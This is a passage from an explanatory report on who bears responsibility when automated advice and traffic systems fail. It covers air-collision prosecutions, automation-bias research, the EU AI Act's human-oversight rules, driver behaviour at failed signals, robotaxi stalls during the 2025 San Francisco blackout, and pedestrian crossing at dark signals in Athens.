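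Under the new rule, a captain who follows the controller instead of TCAS has to show that obeying TCAS would have been dangerous. Previously, the captain could say that the guidance supported either choice.

### Whom the courts convicted

On 4 September 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of Skyguide, the company that runs Swiss air traffic control, of negligent manslaughter over the Überlingen collision, as DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) reported. Three of them, all managers, received suspended one-year prison sentences. The judge said staffing the centre with a single controller at night "goes completely against air traffic security principles".

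The fourth had been in charge of the maintenance work. DW reported a fine of 13,500 Swiss francs and 90 days in jail. The 90 days were probably part of the fine and not a prison term, because Swiss courts set many fines as a number of daily rates, and 90 rates of 150 francs come to 13,500.

The court acquitted four other employees. They must have included the controller who was resting, because the prosecutor had asked for jail sentences for him and the managers. The controller on duty was already dead. In 2004, a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision had stabbed him to death.

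In Japan, prosecutors charged the trainee and his supervisor with professional negligence, but not the 747's captain. The Tokyo District Court acquitted both controllers in 2006. The Tokyo High Court reversed the decision in 2008 and sentenced the trainee to 12 months in prison and the supervisor to 18 months, both suspended. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 2010, with one justice dissenting.

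One question in the case was whether the captain's decision to ignore TCAS broke the causal link between the wrong order and the injuries. The majority held that it did not, because his decision was not abnormal and the controller's order had strongly influenced it. The unclear rules therefore weakened the controllers' defence. As long as a sensible captain might obey a controller over TCAS, a controller who gave a wrong order could expect him to follow it. The defence might be stronger today, since a captain who descended against a command to climb would be breaking a clear rule.

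### Does the nearest person take the blame?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, she argues, public accounts focused on the mistakes of operators or pilots who had been struggling with confusing automation.

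Her claim is that the operator had little control and took the blame anyway. The Überlingen controller did have limited control, since his employer had left him alone with two screens, no visual alert and no working telephone. But the court convicted people above him. It also acquitted the resting controller, who would have been convenient to blame for the empty position.

This is only a partial counterexample. The controller on duty was killed before he could be tried, so the verdict does not show how the court would have treated him. His killer had blamed him, as the person most directly involved, three years before any court examined his managers' conduct.

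The Japanese case fits the second part of the claim better than the first. The two controllers were the only people convicted, and no court punished anyone for the contradictory rules. But the automation had not misled the controllers, because the alert was correct and the trainee picked the wrong flight number himself. He could not control what happened next. TCAS gave the two crews commands that he could not see, and one captain had to choose between the TCAS command and the trainee's instruction.

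After the 2025 collision near Reagan National, the NTSB put most of the blame on the FAA and the design of the airspace, although the controller had failed to issue a safety alert. Accident investigators look for everything that could prevent a repeat, while a prosecutor has to show that a particular person was negligent. An operator whose actions are listed as one of many causes in an accident report may therefore still be the only person prosecuted.

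These accidents are too few to show how often operators take undeserved blame. Elish's cases cannot show it either, because she chose them to illustrate the idea. A proper test would define control, take every accident of a certain type, and have one group of people rate how much control each operator had and another group record who was blamed.

### Measuring the operator's contribution

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer proposed one in *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2020). They ask how much uncertainty about the final action would remain for someone who knew everything the automation had contributed. If the automation's output is enough to predict the action, the person has added little. If the action is still hard to predict, the person must have determined much of it. The measure is a ratio:

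responsibility = H(action, given the automation's output) / H(action)

Here *H* is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a set of possible actions with probabilities *p*, it is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p*, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

Suppose a tool recommends one of two diversions, each equally often. The road operator may always refuse, and then uses the other one. Without seeing the advice, nobody could guess which diversion the operator will use, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the operator refuses 1 recommendation in 100, whichever diversion the tool suggests, the uncertainty that remains after seeing the advice is

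−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

The operator's responsibility is 0.08 / 1, or about 8%. The other figures in this table come from the same calculation.

| Recommendations refused | Operator's responsibility |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 20 | 29% |
| 1 in 5 | 72% |
| 1 in 2 | 100% |

All six operators have the same formal authority, and an organisation could truthfully say that a human makes the decision in each case. By this measure, the first two contribute almost nothing.

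But the measure captures influence, not care or skill. An operator who tossed a coin over every recommendation would score 100%. One who checked each recommendation thoroughly and refused only the 1 in 100 that was dangerous would score 8%, the same as one who refused 1 in 100 at random. The formula gives the careful operator's refusals no extra weight, even though they might prevent every serious accident. An operator who always did the opposite of the advice would score zero, because the advice would predict the action perfectly.

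Douer and Meyer partly address this by also calculating a theoretical value, the share a rational operator would contribute given the abilities of the person and the machine. It falls as the machine becomes better than the person, because a rational operator then defers more often. In the earlier invented example of a conflict alert, a controller with no time to check should act on every alert. That controller's calculated responsibility for how to respond is zero, even though they have done nothing wrong.

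The two researchers tested the model in two laboratory experiments, reported in *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2021). Participants classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. The model predicted fairly well how much they contributed and how responsible they felt, except when they were poor at the task and had a much better system. These participants relied on the system less than they should have, and so took on more responsibility than was good for the result. This disuse agrees with the earlier finding that people fall furthest below the ideal when an aid is most reliable.

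The measure helps distinguish the Japanese case from the kind Elish describes. The Tokyo alert identified two aircraft but did not indicate which should move or how. Nobody could have predicted the trainee's order from the alert alone, so the trainee contributed a large share of it. A controller who approved resolution advice under time pressure, as nearly everyone on the shift did, would have contributed far less. Blaming that controller for a bad recommendation would fit Elish's description much better.

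A low score is a reason to ask whether the operator had the time and information to catch a bad recommendation. It is not enough to decide whether the operator deserves blame, since an employer may have hired them precisely to catch the rare bad one.

### Does being answerable make people check?

One argument for holding operators responsible is that they will then check the advice more carefully. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave a wrong instruction. They could catch both kinds of failure by checking other information on the screen. The researchers made some students accountable for particular aspects of their work, so these students expected to have to justify those aspects afterwards.

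Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. It therefore matters what people are held accountable for, and a control room that reviews only how fast its staff clear incidents has no reason to expect them to check advice more carefully.

In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put 25 airline pilots through simulated flights and made some of them accountable for their performance. Being made accountable had no significant effect. But in both groups, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

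The pilots may already have felt as accountable as they could, since their licences and lives depend on their work, while students in a laboratory have little at stake until a researcher introduces consequences. If this explains the difference, traffic controllers will probably respond more like the pilots. The link between feeling accountable and checking was also only a correlation found after the experiment, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more.

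A more recent experiment, *Check the Box!* (2023) by Cordula Kupfer and colleagues, used an AI tool that recommended job applicants. The researchers told some participants that they were responsible for the decision, and others that the system could make errors. Only the warning about errors led people to check the recommendations more. Choosing applicants is very different from traffic control, but the result casts doubt on whether a statement such as "the human decides" will keep people alert.

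Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that accountability improves thinking mainly when people learn of it before they make up their minds, do not know what their audience wants to hear, and expect questions about how they decided, not just about the result. Control rooms often do not meet these conditions. Managers usually ask about a decision after something has gone wrong, and the operator may know which answer would please them.

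Being answerable can also push people towards accepting advice. Operators can blame the system if they accept a bad recommendation, but they have nobody else to blame if they refuse a good one. Asking for reasons only when operators refuse a plan would save time in a road control room, but it makes this pressure worse because accepting needs no explanation. A control room could correct the imbalance by also asking operators to explain a small random sample of acceptances.

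### What just culture protects

Fear of punishment also stops people from reporting mistakes. Aviation addresses this through *just culture*. The European Union's 2014 regulation on reporting aviation incidents defines it as a culture that does not punish staff for actions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, deliberate violations or destructive acts.

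The regulation protects people mainly from their employers. A company may not penalise staff on the basis of an incident report unless they acted wilfully or seriously disregarded an obvious risk. Governments also may not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches they know of only through a report, but national criminal law takes precedence over this rule. A controller whose mistake injures passengers can still be prosecuted, and the prosecutor will usually have learned of the accident without a report.

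In Japan, the controllers' side argued that prosecuting such mistakes would discourage openness and make flying less safe. One of the Supreme Court justices who upheld the convictions rejected this argument in a separate opinion. The disagreement is hard to settle because passengers benefit when controllers report errors freely, but a general immunity would also protect the careless. Bereaved families can also reasonably ask that someone answer for a death.

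Just culture is useful for advisory systems because its standard compares what operators did with what their training and experience prepared them for. An operator who followed a tool that had been right for months, with no time to check it, would normally meet that standard even if the advice was wrong. An operator who refused good advice for a sensible reason should meet it too. But the standard can protect both operators only if the organisation records what they could see at the time. The Überlingen investigators had no sound recording from the controller's workstation and recommended fitting recorders.

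### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the organisations that make and use AI systems, and these duties apply before any accident happens. Article 14 requires the maker of a system classed as high-risk to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

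Article 14 does not warn about disuse, although experiments have found it at least as often as over-reliance. It also sets no standard for how well people must perform as overseers. An operator who refuses 1 recommendation in 1,000 has the power to disregard the output, as the law requires, but contributes about 1% by Douer and Meyer's measure.

#### Does it cover road traffic?

The Act lists road traffic among its high-risk areas, but only for AI that serves as a *safety component* in managing or operating it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, would classify AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not AI that analyses traffic to improve its flow without directly triggering changes that may affect safety. The Commission would also limit the category to systems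 used by an organisation that its government has formally identified as critical, so the same software could be high-risk in one control room and not in another.

According to the draft, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, and a maker cannot escape the rules just by adding a person. Yet the traffic examples seem to depend on human involvement: software that sets the lights is high-risk, but software that only provides insights is not. The European Commission similarly does not consider a tool that warns electricity control rooms of coming power cuts to be high-risk, partly because the tool "only enriches the decision-making options" of the staff.

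By that reasoning, many advisory systems in road control rooms would not be covered by Article 14, including its warning about automation bias. Yet the Commission counts a translation tool that helps a control centre talk to drivers as high-risk. Both a translation error and a recommendation to divert traffic over a damaged bridge can cause an accident.

The draft may not survive in this form, because the law has since changed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, rewrote the definition of a safety component. AI that only optimises performance or assists users in ways unrelated to safety does not qualify, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does. A maker could argue that bad advice endangers nobody until an operator accepts it. But the evidence on automation bias shows that operators sometimes do accept bad advice, and a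 regulator could reasonably treat that as a foreseeable result of the failure.

#### Aviation, rail and the timetable

Air traffic control, unlike road traffic, is not on the list. Instead, the amended law requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. Article 14 can therefore apply to a European controller's resolution advice only through those rules. This is meant to keep aviation under its own regulators, who already certify equipment and know how controllers work. The drawback is that "take into account" leaves them considerable room to decide what oversight means. Railways are not on the list either, and the Act likewise leaves most of the detail to railway law.

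The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems on the list, including those for road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws. Both dates are later than in the original Act, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one of the standards for high-risk AI had appeared by the time of the update. The new dates do not depend on the remaining standards, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

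As of December 2026, no road control room has to meet Article 14. Systems already in use when the rules begin to apply will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, but those intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A city that buys a high-risk traffic system in 2027 could therefore run it for about three years before the law requires anyone to make sure its operators can oversee it.

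## How do drivers and driverless cars behave when traffic lights go dark?

The EU's rules on oversight assume that an organisation has chosen and trained the person who takes over from a machine. When traffic lights fail, the drivers who happen to be at the junction take over, and in some cities a few of the cars there now have no driver.

### Dark signals and flashing signals

Traffic lights fail in two main ways. A signal that loses power goes dark, and one that still has power but develops a fault often starts flashing. In the United States, a faulty signal may flash red in every direction (red/red flash), or yellow on the main road and red on the side road (yellow/red flash). Flashing red means the same as a stop sign. Flashing yellow means drivers may go through carefully without stopping.

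The rules for a dark signal differ between countries. Many US states, including California, require every driver to stop and then take turns, as at a four-way stop. South African drivers are supposed to do the same. Under the UK Highway Code, drivers should treat the junction as unmarked and proceed with great care, so nobody has priority and nobody has to stop if the way is clear. In Germany, drivers follow the priority signs that stand beside many traffic lights. Where there are no signs, they give way to traffic from the right.

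Each rule has a drawback. An all-way stop is simple and keeps speeds low, but every car on a busy main road has to stop even when the side road is empty. The British rule avoids those needless stops, but two drivers who arrive together have to work out who goes first. The German signs need no electricity and keep the main road moving, but a driver on the side road may wait a long time for a safe gap.

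Any rule for dark signals protects people only if most drivers know it. Someone in Los Angeles who drives straight through a dark signal because they think the bigger road has priority may hit a driver who expected them to stop.

### Why drivers miss the signal or lose track of turns

The danger of a dark signal is that drivers may never look at it, though anyone who looks directly at it can see that it has failed. Drivers normally stop because they notice a red light, and if they notice none, they keep going. Operators rely on alerts in a similar way, and this works only while the system has power. At night, a power cut usually puts out the street lights too, so both the signal and the road are dark, and a driver who does not know the area may not realise there is a junction.

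Drivers who do stop have to take turns, which is much harder on a wide road. With one lane on each of four sides, at most four vehicles are at the front, and each driver has to remember when the other three arrived. With three lanes on each side, there may be 12, some of them hidden behind a van in the next lane. A wide junction also takes longer to cross, so an impatient driver may set off before the previous one has cleared it.

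The official rules are little help. Under the Georgia driver's manual, for example, the first vehicle to arrive at an all-way stop goes first, and if two arrive together, the one on the right goes first. The manual does not cover three or more arriving together.

Truong (2008), in *Observation and Analysis of Driver Behavior at Intersections in Malfunction Flash Mode*, filmed a junction with all-way stop signs near Atlanta and noticed that drivers often alternated between the two roads instead of going strictly by arrival time. After a car on the main road had crossed, the next one on that road would let a car from the side road go. Alternating is easier than remembering the order of arrival, but every driver has to see whose turn it is.

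### What drivers did at flashing signals in Atlanta

Truong mainly studied faulty signals in the Atlanta area that had started flashing. Two earlier students at Georgia Tech had filmed the junctions. Truong used 10 recordings of red/red flash, one of them at a newly installed signal, and 39 of yellow/red flash. For the first hour of each recording, a program compared vehicles' arrival and departure times to identify drivers who failed to stop and those who stopped but went ahead of someone who had arrived earlier.

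#### Red in every direction

When the signals flashed red on both roads, meaning everyone should stop, 16.4% of drivers on the busier road and 12.1% on the quieter one failed to stop. At the junction with all-way stop signs, only 2 to 3% of drivers going straight or turning left failed to stop, though one suburban junction is a weak basis for comparison.

Truong was alarmed that at most sites, nearly all of the drivers who failed to stop did so while other vehicles were present. But these junctions were hardly ever empty. At 10th Street and Peachtree, only 11 of about 1,000 drivers going straight or turning left found no other vehicle there. Comparing how often drivers failed to stop with and without other traffic is fairer. On one of the main-road approaches, the average fell from 22% when no other vehicles were there to 10% when there were vehicles on all three other sides. Drivers who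 broke the rule seem to have been watching the traffic. Some also followed the car in front without making their own stop.

Many drivers who stopped did not take turns. Truong's raw counts for the ten recordings add up to 15,446 occasions when a driver could have gone ahead of someone who had arrived earlier. Drivers did so on 2,229 of them, or 14%. The rate varied little between junctions, staying between 12% and 17% in eight of the ten recordings. Some of these drivers may have had a good reason that the counts don't record, such as the person ahead hesitating or waving them through.

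#### Yellow on the main road

Under yellow/red flash, a driver facing flashing red cannot see whether the other road has red or yellow. In a 1993 survey that Truong cites, 41% of drivers thought the cross traffic would stop, and another 41% did not know what it would do.

Drivers on the main road added to the confusion by stopping when they didn't need to. An earlier analysis of 13 of the Atlanta junctions found that fewer than 20% of main-road drivers stopped at flashing yellow when the side road carried under 200 vehicles an hour, but typically 40 to 60% did when it carried more than 500. At some junctions, as many as half stopped even when no other vehicle was there. A side-road driver who has just seen two cars stop may expect the third to stop too and pull out in front of it.

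On most of the side roads, fewer than 90% of drivers stopped at the flashing red. Many of those who did stop then went ahead of drivers turning left off the main road, who had priority.

Truong recommended using red/red flash everywhere. This would delay main-road traffic, but drivers would have only one pattern to learn, and collisions between cars pulling away from a stop are usually less severe. A colleague who simulated the junctions accepted yellow/red flash where traffic was light and the side road carried at most 30% as much traffic as the main road. But the simulation was mainly about delay, and mixing the two patterns would preserve the uncertainty that makes yellow/red flash risky.

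The study did not count what may be the most dangerous mistake, which is when a side-road driver stops at a yellow/red junction and then misjudges the speed or distance of a car on the main road. In a study of rural Kansas junctions with stop signs on the side road, 11% of accidents involved a driver who ran the stop sign, while 87% involved one who failed to give way. If junctions with faulty signals are similar, how drivers judge gaps in traffic matters more than whether they stop.

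#### Why the figures do not carry over to dark signals

The Atlanta percentages cannot serve as estimates for a blackout, even as a minimum, because flashing and dark signals differ in ways that could make drivers either more or less likely to stop. A flashing red light is bright and means stop, while a dark signal has no light to notice or obey, which suggests that more drivers would fail to stop at it. But a single flashing signal catches drivers by surprise, whereas in a power cut, someone who has just crossed three dark junctions expects the fourth to be dark too. Under an all-way stop rule, drivers at a dark signal also don't have to wonder whether cross traffic has a flashing yellow light.

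About one driver in seven did not stop even at a flashing red light, which undermines the assumption that drivers will behave at a failed signal as they do at a stop sign.

### What it would take to measure the danger of an outage

Counting the crashes during a blackout does not show how many the dark signals caused. Traffic may be much lighter than usual because people have stayed at home, or much heavier because the trains have stopped, and police may not have time to record minor collisions. A useful estimate would compare crashes per vehicle at the affected junctions with the rate at the same junctions and time of day when the power was on.

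South Africa's load shedding is a good opportunity to study how drivers behave at dark signals. The national electricity company cut power to one area after another on a published timetable, often for a few hours at a time, so researchers could compare the same junction on evenings with and without power. They could also compare it with a nearby junction that still had power. But drivers who knew the timetable may have changed their routes, and people who face dark signals every week probably get better at handling them.

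Storm blackouts in the United States are harder to use for measuring how dark traffic lights affect crashes, because wind, rain and fallen trees also cause crashes. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 did not have this problem, but it disrupted trains and phones as well as traffic lights, so a change in crashes that day could have many causes. It also affected both countries at once, which left few places nearby for comparison.

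Faulty flashing signals are also hard to study through crash records, because faults are rare and unpredictable. The earlier Atlanta study noted three crashes at its 13 junctions, two of them under yellow/red flash. That is worrying for so few sites, but three crashes are far too few to calculate a rate.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage affected about 130,000 customers of the utility PG&E, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). It was also the first big public test of how a large fleet of driverless taxis handles dark signals.

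Waymo had designed its driverless cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed and waited until they answered. The staff give advice and do not take control of the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). This reverses the roles in a traffic control room, where automated systems advise the operators, who then act.

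Waymo and the city later described the day in filings to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. The times in this table come from Waymo (2026) and SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), except the start of the main outage, which comes from PG&E.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them for several hours. |
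| 1:09 pm | The main outage begins. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation. A Waymo car is blocking traffic, and they have to move it to make room for other crews. |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts calling cars back because some of its own buildings have lost power. |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers take longer. |
| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send out an ambulance. A stopped Waymo car on the way delays it by 40 minutes. |
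| 5:32 pm | Dispatchers send firefighters to a fire near Grant Avenue and tell driverless car companies to avoid the area. A Waymo car then blocks one of the crews. |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher who has phoned Waymo about that car is still on hold. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service. |

Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

#### How many cars got stuck?

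Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, said the company's cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. This is good evidence that the cars could recognise a dark signal and get across. But a car that blocked a lane for ten minutes before crossing could also count as a success.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo kept its figures on stopped cars confidential at a CPUC conference on 9 January. Waymo released some of them three weeks later. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the CPUC's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to move the rest, including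 some cars that had parked out of the way.

Waymo points out that some of these cars had stopped in ordinary traffic jams, not at dark signals. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four signals crossed.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. It seems to have confused stops with cars, because Waymo had only 829 cars in the area, which made nearly two long stops each on average. SFCTA says people had to retrieve at least 63 cars.

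#### What it did to the city

The city found 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven described Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one bus or tram was 41 minutes late as a result. Most reports came from members of the public. The busiest period was between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, a step that stops new trips but does not clear cars that are already stuck.

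Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city documented at least four. The city believes its count is too low, because staff were too busy to write everything down. It acknowledges that it often cannot separate the delay caused by the cars from the delay caused by the blackout.

Waymo's phone line for emergency services also failed. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold, while handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual. One call to Waymo lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets.

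Waymo had had some warning during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers called the same line five times without an effective response. The company acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

Neither filing compares the cars with human drivers at the same junctions. Tesla said its robotaxis were unaffected, but they had human drivers on board. Human drivers would not have waited for remote advice, but if they behaved as they did in Atlanta, many would have failed to stop or wait their turn. Waymo's cars may have been safer than human drivers at each crossing while blocking the streets more.

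### How a small question becomes a long queue

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. A confirmation check takes little time for one car, but in a blackout hundreds of cars may need one at once.

In an invented example, a company has 100 remote staff who each take half a minute to answer a request from a driverless car, so together they can answer 200 a minute. On a normal day, 100 requests arrive every minute, so the company appears to have twice the staff it needs. Then the power fails, 300 requests arrive every minute, and the backlog grows by 100 a minute. After ten minutes, 1,000 cars are waiting, and a new request waits five minutes (1,000 ÷ 200) before anyone looks at it.

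Bringing in 50 more people at that point would raise capacity to 300 a minute. The backlog would stop growing but not shrink. If requests instead fell back to 100 a minute, the original staff would still need ten minutes to clear it.

The numbers are much larger than San Francisco's, where 7,000 crossings in a day would be only about ten a minute. Waymo has not disclosed how many remote staff it had for each car, so nobody outside the company can do the same calculation for the real event. But a company with a fleet of any size can manage with few remote staff as long as its cars need help at different times, and a power cut makes them need it at the same time.

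The real queue may have been worse than simple arithmetic would predict, because a waiting car can block others, which then need help too. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He speculated that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could have added to the delay. If staff answer requests in order, a car holding up an ambulance has to wait behind cars that are in nobody's way. Staff may also try to help a car that cannot move until the one in front of it does.

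Smith also questions whether a car that stops in a traffic lane to wait for help is as independent as its maker says. Engineers grade automated driving from level 0 to level 5. A level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without a person's help, while a level 3 car may need someone to take over. Smith says a car that pauses in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

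#### Fewer questions

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that it can react sooner. Staff can also now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more information and reduces the requests they send. In the invented example, cutting requests from 300 a minute to 150 would have prevented the backlog without extra staff.

The second change also removes some human checks when the streets are unusually disorderly. Waymo says it introduced the checks out of caution when it had far fewer cars. Removing them is sensible if staff nearly always told the cars to go ahead, but less so if staff regularly stopped cars from making mistakes. In its account of the blackout, Waymo does not say how often staff stopped them.

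Sending fewer requests to staff would not help a car that still needed an answer and could not get one. Smith notes that if the mobile phone network had also failed, the cars might have been unable to reach staff at all. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules requiring backup remote operations for such emergencies, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

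### What regulators have done since

San Francisco's supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. Waymo apologised and said it had improved the training of its emergency phone staff and begun to rank problems by urgency. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

On 28 April, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds (CBS News, *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*). They must also be able to get their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an instruction, and the DMV has set training standards for remote staff (Skye Jacobs, *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*). Police can now report a company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, and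 the DMV can restrict or withdraw the company's permit.

The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July. They stem from a 2024 law, so California had been planning such rules before the blackout. The blackout showed why they were needed, because a company that kept a dispatcher on hold for most of an hour would have missed the 30-second limit.

The state also passed a law, SB 1246, at the end of September. From 2028, local authorities will be able to fine a company up to $10,000 if its vehicle obstructs emergency workers for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The law might have applied to the case of the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late. But a car could delay a fire crew for 20 minutes without risking this fine, so the DMV's two-minute rule is much closer to what firefighters need.

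KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the DMV ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways in November 2026, but the order was because of incidents in construction zones.

San Francisco had asked state regulators in February for more preventive measures. It wants every company to write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, consult the city about it, and test it in joint exercises, on the road if necessary. It also wants to know where and for how long cars get stuck. Koopman similarly thinks regulators should demand proof that a fleet could cope with an earthquake. Unlike a fine, which can only follow a delay, an exercise could reveal before a real emergency that a company has too few remote staff.

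## How do pedestrians cross when the crossing lights are out of service?

Pedestrians usually have to decide alone whether there is time to cross, whereas a driverless car in San Francisco that was unsure about a dark signal could stop and wait for remote staff to answer. The law may require drivers to stop or give way when a signal fails, but the Atlanta recordings suggest that pedestrians cannot rely on drivers to do so.

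### How long a gap, and how long a wait?

The gap in traffic a pedestrian needs depends on the width of the road and their walking speed. On a road 12 metres wide, someone who walks at 1.2 metres a second takes 10 seconds to cross. With 3 seconds to look, decide and step off the kerb, they need a gap of 13 seconds. A frail person who walks at 0.8 metres a second takes 15 seconds to cross and needs a gap of 18 seconds.

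How long they wait for such a gap depends on the traffic. If vehicles arrive at random and never slow down for pedestrians,

mean wait = (e^(qt) − 1)/q − t

Here *q* is the number of vehicles that pass per second, *t* is the gap needed in seconds, and *e* is about 2.718. With 600 vehicles an hour, *q* is 1/6, or one vehicle every six seconds on average.

The formula gives the average wait, which is the average number of gaps a pedestrian turns down multiplied by the average length of those gaps. The faster walker needs a gap of at least 13 seconds. Only about 11% of gaps at this flow are that long, so this walker lets an average of 7.7 gaps go by, each about 4.3 seconds long, and waits 33 seconds. The slower walker needs at least 18 seconds. Only 5% of gaps are that long, so this walker lets an average of 19 go by and waits 97 seconds.

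| Walking speed | Gap needed | Mean wait, 600 vehicles an hour | Mean wait, 1,200 vehicles an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 metres a second | 13 seconds | 33 seconds | 3.5 minutes |
| 0.8 metres a second | 18 seconds | 97 seconds | 20 minutes |

The slower walker needs a gap that is less than 40% longer, but waits almost three times as long for it. If the traffic doubles, the calculated wait becomes unrealistically long. Few people will stand at a kerb for 20 minutes, so they take a shorter gap, step out and trust a driver to brake, or go somewhere else. On a busy road, the formula is therefore a better guide to how tempted people are to take a risk than to how long they actually wait.

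Real traffic also tends to come in bunches, because working signals further up the road release it that way. This leaves longer gaps and shortens the wait for pedestrians. In a wide power cut those signals fail too, so the bunches may disappear.

### One hour at Omonoia Square

In *When the Lights Go Out*, Roussou, Ziakopoulos and colleagues (2026) used smartphones on tripods to film a junction at Omonoia Square, in central Athens, for an hour in daylight while its signals were not working. They divided the hour into phases in which only pedestrians or only vehicles used the junction. They report 19 of each, averaging 12.7 seconds for pedestrians and 55.8 seconds for vehicles.

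Pedestrians often waited more than a minute. Usually one person stepped out and others followed, in groups of about six to ten. Some people waited for enough others to join them, even when the road looked clear. Queuing drivers blocked the crossing, and a few drove on the pavement to get past. The phases stayed about the same length over the hour.

Older people let gaps go by that the researchers considered safe, and some waited more than two minutes. They may have been right to wait, because a 14-second gap that is long enough for someone who needs 13 seconds to cross is much too short for someone who needs 18. An observer who judged gaps by an average walker's speed could wrongly conclude that slower walkers were being timid.

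The traffic was also too heavy for anyone to wait for a clear road. The averages in the paper imply that about 68 vehicles went through in each vehicle phase, or 1.2 a second. If they had arrived at random, the mean wait for a 13-second gap would have been more than two months. People must have crossed when the traffic slowed or queued, or stepped out to make drivers stop. That takes a different skill from timing a gap, because the pedestrian has to guess what a driver will do.

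#### Do the numbers add up?

The reported figures fit 48 phases of each kind better than 19. At the average lengths reported, 48 of each would fill 55 minutes of the hour, while 19 would fill only 22. Roussou and colleagues also reported 46 degrees of freedom when they compared pedestrian phases with and without older people. In a simple comparison of two groups, the degrees of freedom are two less than the number of phases, so 48 phases would give 46 and 19 would give 17. The reported p-value, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance, also matches 46 degrees of freedom.

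The analysis almost certainly used 96 phases in total, and the 38 given in the text is probably a mistake. The average durations also support 96. Pedestrian phases lasted an average of 13.7 seconds when an older person was present and 5.5 seconds when none was. These figures give the overall average of 12.7 seconds if 42 of 48 pedestrian phases included an older person, but no split of 19 pedestrian phases does. The discrepancy matters little, because vehicles had about 82% of the combined vehicle and pedestrian time under either count.

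Other problems are more serious. The researchers also used software to count the people and vehicles in the video, and they describe its results as close to the manual counts. But from minute to minute, the two pedestrian counts had a correlation of −0.22, so the software tended, if anything, to count fewer pedestrians when people counted more. For vehicles, the correlation was only 0.24, and the software was off by an average of 43 vehicles a minute. The automated counts therefore don't support the manual ones.

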